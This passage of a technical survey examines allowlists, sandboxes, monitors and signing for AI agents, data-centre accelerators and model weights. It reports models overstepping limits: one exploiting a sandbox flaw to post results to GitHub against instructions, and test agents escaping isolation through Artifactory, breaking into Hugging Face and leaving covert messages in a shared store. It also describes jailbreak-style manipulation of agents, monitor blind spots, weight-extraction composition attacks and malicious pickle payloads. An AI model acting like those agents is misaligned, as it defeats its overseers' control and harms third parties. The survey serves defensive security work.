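The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model to judge the first one's inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past these defences. They often told an agent that they were administrators or were debugging it, and it regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its environment. Models that judge commands tended to accept requests to run tests or install packages because programmers do both constantly, but either can run an attacker's code. The team found that command allowlists also gave only limited protection against manipulation, but it still recommends a very short one, inside an isolated environment, for agents that need a shell.

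Network restrictions made a clearer difference. When an agent could connect only to the few destinations it needed, the testers couldn't take direct control of its environment. They had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable, and some sessions ended with the agent refusing to continue. They could still persuade agents to reveal passwords in the chat, which the network rules allowed. NVIDIA advises keeping such secrets where the agent can't reach them.

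This is useful evidence from people who attacked real systems, but NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each attack succeeded with and without a given defence. NVIDIA also sells products for building agents and recommends one of its own as a sandbox.

### Asking the user

An agent's gate can also leave the decision to a person, like the prompting gates that Sedgewick and colleagues describe. NVIDIA warns that users who see many requests may start approving them without reading them, a habit often called approval fatigue.

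A user who has approved thousands of harmless requests from an agent is unlikely to read the next one carefully. As a hypothetical example, if an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 were harmful, the user would see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving about 9,999 harmless ones.

Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts, because an action that can't affect anything important needs no approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. In the example, that would leave 32 prompts a day instead of 200. The figure measures convenience, and doesn't show whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully or how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

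NVIDIA proposes combining a denylist with an allowlist and using approval only for unusual cases. The organisation sets the denylist, which covers sensitive files and which no user can override. The agent can read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files, and can perform a few other listed operations. Everything else is refused by default and needs approval each time, because NVIDIA considers it inadequate for one approval to cover later requests.

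### Where the limits failed in 2026

OpenAI's reports show that a persistent model can escape a sandbox. In one internal test, the company told a model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model instead spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then posted the results on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met such restrictions.

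A more serious incident followed in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test had no internet access but could use Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

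The restriction failed at the one destination the agents were allowed to use. Artifactory needed internet access to download packages, so anyone who could control its requests had internet access too. An approved interpreter weakens an allowlist of programs in much the same way, because it lets others do things they couldn't do directly. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after an outage in early July, before it understood what the agents had been doing. On the day the timeline marks the rebuild as complete, agents regained internet access by another route through Artifactory.

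The agents had also used Artifactory as a message board, first by writing files and later by creating folders with messages in their names. An agent that is allowed to store data on a shared service can send messages to anyone else who can read that data, whether or not the operator intended this.

Sandboxes are still useful. The models in the July test had reduced safeguards, a task that rewarded breaking into software, and a great deal of time. NVIDIA's testers found that tight network restrictions slowed them down, and most attackers are probably less persistent than OpenAI's agents were. But the incident makes it hard to rely on a sandbox alone for the most capable models.

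Before the July incident came to light, OpenAI had responded to the GitHub upload and similar failures by adding a monitor that examines a model's whole series of actions, because a problem may not be visible in any single step. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model behind those failures had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no figures. Such a monitor looks for signs of trouble and lets everything else continue, so it has the weaknesses of a denylist, including the risk that a model will learn what the monitor misses.

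An operator could also remove the route that the agents used. A package store doesn't need an internet connection if somebody fills it in advance, and agents can't leave messages in a store that they can only read. But the agents can then install only the packages in the store, and somebody has to decide which ones to approve.

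## Which code is checked in an AI data centre

An operator who fills a package store with approved packages has checked only part of the code that a training job uses. Suppose a researcher submits a script, train.py, to train a language model on 1,000 accelerators, and the operator wants all the code involved to be on an allowlist. The code comes in layers, and current checks get weaker towards the top layer.

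| Layer | Signed today? | Who signs | Main obstacle to a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Usually | Chip and server makers | The operator can rarely inspect it |
| Host system | Usually, but Linux seldom checks ordinary programs when they start | Linux distributor or operator | The operator has to turn on a gate |
| Container | Sometimes | Whoever built it | A running job can add code |
| AI framework and scripts | Packages sometimes, scripts rarely | Package publishers | Python runs any script it is given |
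| GPU kernels | Rarely | Usually nobody | Many do not exist until the job runs |

### From the firmware to the training script

Firmware is signed more often than code at any other layer. Recent NVIDIA GPUs, for example, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Even so, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, and malware in it can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

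The baseboard management controller is a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. It can install firmware updates and change how the server starts, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to tamper with all the software the server runs. Signing the firmware doesn't prevent this if the firmware has a security hole. The operator can use attestation to confirm that a server loaded the maker's official firmware, but usually can't read the source code and has to trust the maker. Network cards and storage controllers have their own firmware, often from other makers.

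An allowlist is most practical on the host system. A Linux distributor signs the kernel and its drivers, and the main distributions refuse unsigned drivers when Secure Boot is on. Operators sometimes compile the accelerator's driver themselves to match their kernel, and then have to sign it with their own key. Linux normally checks a program's signature when installing it but not when starting it, unless the operator turns on a gate such as IPE or fapolicyd. IPE suits these hosts because the operator chooses what is on them and can give thousands of them the same disk image.

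The researcher's job usually runs in a container, which packages a program with the libraries and files it needs. A container starts from an image, which has a hash, and whoever builds the image can sign it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, accepts unsigned images by default, though an operator can make it refuse them. Any signature check happens before the container starts. If train.py then downloads a package or writes a new program to disk, the image's signature does not cover the new code.

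The container holds an AI framework, usually PyTorch, which provides ready-made parts for building and training models. It depends on many packages from other publishers. Guo and Tomlinson mention a December 2022 attack in which somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly test versions needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own site, but the installer downloaded the public one instead. Python's installer can reject any package whose hash is not on an allowlist, which would have blocked the malicious package. However, the test versions changed every night, so somebody would have had to update the allowlist every night too.

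The last piece of code on the host is the training script, train.py. Researchers may change such a script many times a day and rarely sign it. A gate that approves the Python interpreter lets it run any version of the script, as it does on an accountant's PC.

### GPU kernels that do not exist until the job runs

The accelerators run GPU kernels to do the calculations in train.py. Some kernels come ready-made in the chip maker's libraries, which an operator can approve by hash. PyTorch can compile others while the job runs, because a kernel made for one calculation is often faster than a general one.

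Suppose the script adds two matrices (tables of numbers), doubles every entry and replaces any negative entry with zero. With three separate kernels, the accelerator would write the whole table to memory after each step and read it back for the next. PyTorch's compiler can produce a single kernel that does all three:

1. It records the operations that the Python code asks for.
2. It merges operations that can share a kernel, which programmers call *fusion*, and writes source code for the merged kernel in a language called Triton.
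3. Further compilers turn this source code into machine code for the particular model of GPU.
4. The job passes the machine code to the GPU's driver, which loads it onto the accelerator.

The machine code in step 4 may never have existed before. It depends on which operations the compiler merged, the GPU model, the compiler version and often the size of the matrices. The compiler may also time several variants of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two runs of the same script can use different kernels. An allowlist of hashes can cover only code that already exists, so a gate that relied on one would block each new kernel and stop the job.

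Compiling every possible kernel beforehand would take a lot of work. As a made-up example, if 200 merged kernels each had to be compiled for 10 matrix sizes and 3 GPU models, with 4 variants of each combination, the allowlist would need 24,000 hashes, and a new version of the compiler could change most of them. Microsoft's .NET framework causes a similar problem for allowlists on Windows.

The host's check also can't identify a GPU kernel as code. Linux treats the GPU kernel as data that an approved program sends to a device, much as it treats a script as data that Python reads. IPE can check the compiler and the driver but not the machine code that passes between them. The driver or the accelerator would have to check that code, and in ordinary use NVIDIA's driver loads GPU kernels without requiring a signature.

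A GPU kernel can't open a file or a network connection by itself, but it can read and write its job's accelerator memory, which may hold a model's weights and users' data. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research that used Rowhammer attacks on GPUs to make a model much less accurate. In these attacks, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change.

An operator could compile all kernels on a separate build server, sign them, and forbid compilation in the data centre. This suits a service that runs the same model for months, but it would slow down researchers who change their models every day. Alternatively, the operator could approve the compiler and have it sign whatever it produces. This would be much more convenient, but it resembles approving whatever a trusted installer puts on a PC. A malicious script could use the approved compiler to produce a malicious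 kernel with a valid signature.

That option also makes the compiler an attractive target. The attackers of 2022 impersonated torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of the Triton compiler, which is the component that would do the signing.

### NIST's advice on users' own code

Supercomputer centres faced this problem long before AI companies did, because scientists there write and compile their own programs. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to these centres. One of these controls, CM-7(5), is the deny-all, permit-by-exception rule, which allows only software on an approved list to run. According to the draft, keeping such a list may be impractical where users can bring in or compile software, because somebody would have to update it continuously. The draft also limits SI-7, the control for checking that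 software has not changed, to system software.

For users' own programs, NIST relies on isolation. It divides a centre into zones for login, computing, storage and management. Users may run their own programs only in the login and computing zones, without administrator privileges, and the centre should consider separating projects from each other. The operator can therefore keep a strict allowlist for the machines that control the centre while scientists compile their own programs elsewhere.

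Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. In July, Guo and Tomlinson applied the same four zones to AI data centres, as groundwork for future guidelines that will build on the supercomputer rules. Their recommendations include monitoring, hardware roots of trust and human approval before a model goes into production, but not an allowlist for the code that users compile.

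Isolation protects less in an AI company than in a supercomputer centre. A scientist's simulation mostly handles the scientist's own data, so a bad program mainly harms its author. But an AI researcher's script may load the weights of the company's most valuable model into the computing zone, where the script can read them even if it is kept out of the storage zone.

Data centres that rent out accelerators also face what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want to keep their data and applications private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and the operator wants protection from malicious code that customers may bring. An operator that had to read a customer's code before approving it would see some of what the customer wanted to hide.

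### What Anthropic, Google and Apple check

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that it used binary allowlisting on employees' devices. This ordinary office use of an allowlist makes it harder for malware on an employee's laptop to misuse that person's access to model weights, but it doesn't control what the accelerators run.

Google's check is closer to the accelerators. The Borg system assigns work to machines in Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg controls whether a job can start. Each service has a policy, which typically requires that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that a trusted build system compiled it. The build system signs a record of the source code it used, and the check compares this record with the policy. New services can begin in an audit mode, and engineers can override the check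 in an emergency, which leaves a record for others to review.

The main purpose is to stop a single employee from running unreviewed code on users' data. Because the gate checks where a program came from, Google doesn't need to add a hash by hand for every new version. Approval still only means that engineers have vouched for the code, and two engineers can overlook the same flaw. A check at the start of a job also doesn't cover GPU kernels that the job compiles later.

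Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is probably the strictest allowlist that anyone has described for a large AI service. Apple's AI features send it requests that are too demanding for a phone to handle. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed. They load the list of approved code at startup, and nobody can change it while the server is running. The servers can't generate new processor code at run time, and they have no remote shell through which an administrator could type commands.

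Apple also records each software release in a public log and publishes the software images for outside researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, a user's phone checks the server's attestation, and it sends the request only if the server is running a release from the log. Apple could still sign malicious software, but phones would not send requests to a server running it unless Apple had also listed it in the log.

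Apple can be this strict partly because the servers only run models that Apple has already trained, on chips and software that Apple designs. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) lists the service's AI software as proprietary in a comparison of secure accelerator systems. Most researchers who train models, by contrast, expect to use PyTorch and to change their code constantly.

### The SL5 draft

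*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed proposal for a gate around model training. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. A system at this level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research.

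The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in March 2025, released version 0.1 in March 2026. It wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft is not binding and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the Task Force says this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

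The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains *Weight Enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings, happens inside an enclave.

Two controls determine what may run there. The first is CM-7(5), the rule that NIST considered potentially impractical for supercomputer users. Thiergart and colleagues apply it in full inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed. They also prohibit interactive coding environments, in which researchers run a few lines and see the result before writing more. To examine a model's internal calculations, a researcher would have to write a complete script, perhaps try it on a less sensitive model outside, and submit it for testing and signing. The researcher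 would have to repeat this process to investigate any new question the result raised.

The other control, SI-7(15), concerns signatures. Under the government catalogue's version, organisations authenticate chosen software before installation. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to verify all code before execution, including "operator binaries", the machine code for single mathematical operations such as multiplying two matrices. Their version therefore covers GPU kernels, and a kernel compiled during a job could not run unless it had first been tested and signed.

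Outside the enclaves the rules are looser, because the Task Force expects AI companies to use their models to automate research. A model might write and run thousands of small experiments, too many for people to review. Under the draft, code that has not passed full human review can run in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges, and the rest of the network should use allowlisting. A sensitive model can therefore write an experiment but cannot run its own code next to its weights.

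This arrangement needs a connection between the enclave and the experiments, which a thief might use to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit the rate at which data can leave. Stealing *S* bytes of weights through a connection limited to *r* bytes per second takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. For a hypothetical one-terabyte model, the minimum is just under 12 days at one megabyte per second and about three years at 10 kilobytes per second.

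The limit works even if an attacker has got past the code checks unnoticed. But a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would allow only about 1,700 words of English a second, shared among everyone using the enclave, including AI agents. The draft suggests saving space by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only an outline of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out. It sets no figure for the limit and notes that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

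Code for experiments that need the sensitive weights, such as further training of the model, still has to go through signing. How much this would slow research depends on how long testing and signing take, and the draft gives no target for that. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. They leave specific measures against such models to a later version, although many of the defences against states would also apply to these models.

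### Permitted operations in a forbidden combination

Signing every operation is not enough, because an attacker may be able to combine signed operations into something nobody approved. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They consider an attacker who controls the host, which determines what the accelerator does and in what order.

Suppose the accelerator has signed code for multiplying matrices and for copying results to the host. Any language model needs both. Let *W* be a matrix of secret weights. In normal use, the accelerator multiplies it by a matrix *X* that represents a user's text, and later steps turn the product into an answer. An attacker can instead choose the identity matrix *I*, which has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it changes nothing:

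*WI* = *W*

This approved multiplication produces the secret matrix itself, and the approved copying operation then delivers it to the host, even though every signature is valid. Return-oriented programming does something similar on an ordinary processor.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) demonstrates a smaller version of the problem on an accelerator built from programmable logic. To start a matrix multiplication, the processor makes 12 separate writes that specify where the inputs and weights are, where the result goes, and how large the matrices are. Suppose one approved job reads private data and puts the result in protected memory, and another reads public data and puts the result in shared memory. Software that combines the first job's input location with the second job's output location can send a result based on private data to shared memory, using only approved values.

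In a software simulation, a gate that checked each write separately let such mixed jobs through, while one that checked the whole job blocked them all. El-Hadedy then built the second kind of gate. A separate circuit board encrypts and numbers each approved job, and the gate passes no part of a job to the accelerator until it has verified the whole job and confirmed that its number is higher than the previous job's. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

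The chip in these tests was far smaller than a data-centre GPU. The gate treats each multiplication as a separate job, and one pass through the model took 210 jobs. Software can't reorder or repeat these jobs, but it can skip some, so the gate doesn't guarantee that the whole calculation matches the approved one.

### Checking the order of tasks

One remedy, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is for the accelerator's firmware to check the whole sequence of operations. Their example is a research system called Ascend-CC. Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, built it by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. They designed it on the assumption that everything on the host, including the operating system, may be malicious.

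The system uses message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short number computed from some data and a secret key, and only someone with the key can produce or check it. The model's owner shares a key *K*ₘ with the accelerator, and the user who supplies the data shares another key, *K*ᵤ. For a model with three operations, whose binaries are *B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃, the process is roughly this:

1. On a trusted machine, the owner encrypts the weights and binaries and computes *S* = MAC(*K*ₘ; *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃). Changing the order of the binaries would change *S*. The owner sends *S* to the user.
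2. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and queues a list of tasks. Each task contains the memory address of the binary it should run.
3. The host sends these addresses to the user, who returns one MAC of the addresses and another of *S*, both made with *K*ᵤ.
4. When the host gives the order to start, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task list.
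5. The accelerator checks the addresses in the task list against the user's first MAC. It then decrypts the binaries, recomputes *S* from them and checks it against the second.
6. If everything matches, the accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the tasks. It encrypts the result before the host can read it.

The host loses access in step 4, before the checks begin, because it could otherwise wait for a check to succeed and then swap a binary. If the host adds, removes or reorders a task, the addresses no longer match and the accelerator stops.

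Checking the order would not be enough by itself, because the host also decides where the output goes. It could name the memory that holds the weights as the output area, and the approved final step would then copy the weights to the host. Dhar and colleagues prevent this with a separate rule. The accelerator tracks what each area of memory contains and lets the host copy out only the model's encrypted output. They also block debugging commands that could inspect memory.

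The extra work slowed a model with 125 million weights by just 0.91% and one with 8 billion by 0.028%, not counting a one-time setup. Programmers could keep using PyTorch. But the tests covered only running models that fit on one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a model with 70 billion weights. They didn't measure how the method would perform when thousands of accelerators train a model together and constantly exchange data.

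The method also works best when the whole sequence of operations is known before the job starts. PyTorch can prepare a complete graph of operations in advance, which gives the firmware a list to check. In its interactive mode, PyTorch sends each operation to the accelerator as soon as the script calls it, when the next one may still be undetermined. Researchers often use this mode because it makes their code easier to debug.

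A successful check shows that the accelerator is running the sequence the model's owner prepared. The owner has vouched for the sequence, in the sense used for ordinary programs. If attackers compromise the owner's build server, as they did SolarWinds', a malicious sequence will pass the check and the accelerator will run it.

### Verified fused kernels

The other remedy in the SL5 draft is to give the host fewer operations to combine. The operator would allow only fused kernels that somebody has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. Instead of separate operations for multiplying, adding and copying, the accelerator might offer one large kernel that takes in a user's text and returns only the model's next word. The host then couldn't extract the weights by requesting a single multiplication with the identity matrix.

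Verification is the stronger form of approval because it would show that a kernel is safe in one stated respect. Cohen's result doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular kernel. Verification also doesn't require the chip maker to add a sequence check to the firmware. However, Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the software more complex to build.

Large kernels are harder to verify than small ones, and a change to the model's design could require a new kernel and a new proof, so the approach probably suits a finished model better than research on new designs. Training is even harder to verify because it produces new weights, and the verifier would have to show that these can be written only to approved storage.

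The draft lists as an open question whether each remedy is feasible for training, further training, running and studying models. Neither has yet been shown to work for the largest models.

### What today's accelerators lack

The SL5 rules also depend on hardware that operators can't yet buy. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the draft's example, can isolate their memory and verify code, but only with the help of a trusted execution environment on the host's processor. This protected area is meant to stay secure even if the operating system is compromised. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control these protections itself, so that an attacker who defeats the host's processor still can't read the weights or substitute code.

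They also report that chip makers' security claims for current products exclude physical attacks, such as someone opening a server and connecting probes to the chips, and that these products have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks. An accelerator that met the draft's requirements would encrypt the data it exchanges with other accelerators and resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, including its computing cores and memory.

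Dhar and colleagues built Ascend-CC without altering the chip, which suggests that firmware changes alone could close part of the gap. They expect their design to extend to GPUs and other accelerators that work through a list of tasks, but they tested it only on Huawei's. An operator usually can't make such changes, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The operator therefore depends on the manufacturer for a better check on the top layer of code.

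New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip makers while the next designs can still be changed. They don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

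## Model weights as files to be approved

Even an accelerator that ran only signed code would have to load a model's weights, which checks on code treat as data. A model file can do harm in two ways. It may contain hidden code that runs on the host when a program loads the model. Or the weights may make the model behave badly, for instance by writing insecure software whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Newer file formats largely solve the problem of hidden code. Harmful behaviour is much harder to check for, because nobody can reliably detect it by inspecting the weights.

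### How a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. PyTorch's saving and loading functions use it by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. A pickle file contains a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain, these instructions can import and call almost any Python function. A library might use this to call a function that reads weights from another file. An attacker can use it as follows:

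1. One instruction imports os.system, a function that passes a line of text to the command shell.
2. The next supplies the text, perhaps a command that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.
3. The last calls the function with that text.

The shell runs the command while the model is still loading. The rest of the file can rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. An allowlist of programs doesn't prevent this, because both Python and the shell are on it.

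Pickle files are common on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of its repositories (model folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that newer models mostly use other formats, though the earlier study included old repositories and identified pickle files by name alone. The recent pickle files include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

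### Scanners and strict loaders

Hugging Face checks uploaded pickle files with a scanner called PickleScan, which looks for functions that attackers are known to use. Such a scanner is mainly a denylist, and attackers can get around it by using a function that isn't on the list. For example, Python's documentation tool, pydoc, includes a function that can run shell commands, and another scanner, ModelScan, missed an attack that used it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) also found that four scanners all missed a malicious pickle file after it was compressed with gzip, a standard tool.

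A strict loader applies an allowlist instead. PyTorch's strict loader, weights_only, has been the default since version 2.6. It permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild tables of numbers and a few other simple types. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

Kellas and colleagues compared the two approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They also tested their own loader, PickleBall, which analyses each AI library's source code and makes an allowlist of the functions that a genuine model from that library needs. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same files, including their own ModelShield, which runs a model in an isolated process and looks for harmful patterns in its system calls.

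| Tool | What it does | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Looks for suspicious functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Looks for forbidden functions and known flaws | 2 | 91 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and looks for four system calls | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for 195 patterns | 37 | 0 |
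| weights_only | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

Only the two allowlists stopped every malicious model, and both rejected many harmless ones. All 95 harmless models that weights_only rejected came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, so the number of harmless models it rejects depends heavily on which libraries people use. In a separate survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained at least one model that weights_only would reject.

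The scanners' miss rates are less certain. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models, so the collection probably contains too few that were designed to avoid detection. On the other hand, 23 of the 37 models that ModelShield missed did nothing harmful when run, and most of these only printed a message. It seems reasonable for a strict loader to block such files anyway, since a model doesn't need to print messages while loading.

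Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and was downloaded 108 times before anyone detected it. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

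False alarms are hard to avoid because harmless and malicious files use some of the same functions. For example, getattr fetches a named part of an object. Files for popular image-recognition models use it to rebuild the model, but attackers can also use it to reach forbidden functions. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. PickleScan missed none of the malicious models it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, and it failed to read about a fifth of all the models.

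Their own scanner, DITTO, works through the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones, then asks a language model whether the sequence looks malicious. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones. With a different language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92, so the result depends heavily on the choice of language model.

A scanner that can't read a format may also give false reassurance. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two test attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. An allowlist would have blocked any format not on the list.

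Strict loaders have weaknesses too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* describes a flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.6, that let a malicious file run commands even with weights_only turned on. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.10, that let a file corrupt memory and potentially run code. An attacker might also combine permitted functions into something harmful, as in return-oriented programming, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall.

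A more common problem may be that people turn the strict loader off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, did so because their own models wouldn't load with it. Users can instead add the missing functions to the allowlist, but they have to judge for themselves whether each one is safe.

### Formats that hold no code

A simpler solution is to store weights in a format that has no instructions. Hugging Face released one called safetensors in 2022. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes its layout as a header followed by raw numbers. The header lists each table's name, dimensions, number format and position in the file. For example, it might record that a table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers and occupies the first 33,554,432 bytes after the header. The loader copies those bytes into memory and never has to call a function named in the file.

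EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. According to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), a malformed header can still cause problems, such as crashing the loader by giving two tables overlapping positions. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced.

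Estimates of how many models use the format vary widely, presumably because they count different things. The fingerprinting paper counts more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, which would be well over a third of the 1.8 million models there in mid-2025. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) puts the share at 6.6%.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs when a program loads the model. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of recent language models that used safetensors for the weights but included a pickle file of training settings. An operator who wants to rule out hidden code therefore has to check the whole folder, not just the largest files.

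### Why approving the program does not approve the model

Suppose an operator approves vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The gate checks vLLM when it starts, and vLLM then loads whichever weights are specified in its settings. It can therefore run a carefully tested model or one trained to help with cyberattacks, just as an approved Python interpreter can run any script.

The operator therefore needs a second check for weights. The inference program could compare the files with an allowlist before loading them, or the operator could let it read only from a store of approved models.

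Somebody still has to decide which models to put in that store. *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains that people can't simply inspect a model's weights for malice as they might inspect ordinary software. Testing the model's behaviour can provide some evidence, but with only the files, an approver can either recognise the model or rely on somebody who vouches for it, which are the two weaker kinds of approval.

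### Signing a model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies code signing to models. A large model may come in dozens of files, including settings and a vocabulary as well as weights, and one signature can cover them all. It works roughly like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
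3. The publisher signs the manifest using Sigstore, a certificate or an ordinary pair of keys.
4. The recipient checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the expected publisher.
5. The recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The last step fails if anyone has changed even one setting. The recipient should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, since an attacker could leave the signed weights unchanged and add a pickle file beside them.

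OpenSSF says signing is especially important because the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it. A valid signature shows the deploying team that it has the files the training team signed. It doesn't show what data the training team used or how the model behaves, and a signed pickle file can still run malicious code.

Model signing is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) followed in June. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. By July 2026, OpenSSF was also applying the method to data sets and AI agents' workflows.

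### What happens when someone changes an approved model

Suppose a hospital approves a model with 8 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, so the files take up 16 gigabytes. The hospital then wants to adapt the model.

The hospital first fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 5,000 of its own letters. This changes most of the weights slightly, so the new files have new hashes. The model may have learned only the hospital's writing style, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour drastically. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples.

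The hospital next compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, which reduces it to about 4 gigabytes, plus a little for scaling factors. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.35 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. The compressed model usually answers much as before, perhaps a little less accurately. However, researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves maliciously only after a user compresses it, so tests of the full-precision original would not reveal the problem.

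Finally, one department adds an adapter, a small file that adjusts the model for a particular task. A common method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. If the department keeps the adapter in a separate file, the main model's hash doesn't change. A gate that checks only the main file will therefore approve the combination, even if the adapter removes the model's safeguards.

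A hash can't measure any of these changes, so a gate based on hashes treats a tiny adjustment to one weight the same as the removal of every safeguard, because neither version is on the list.

One alternative is to approve the process that produced the new version. A compression program can be set up to produce the same output every time, so a second party could repeat the compression and compare hashes, as with reproducible builds. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because accelerators may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The hospital could instead sign a record of the original model, the training data and the program it used. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this general kind. A reviewer could use the record to reject a version trained on suspicious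 data, but would still need to test a version whose record looked fine.

### Admitting only the original versions

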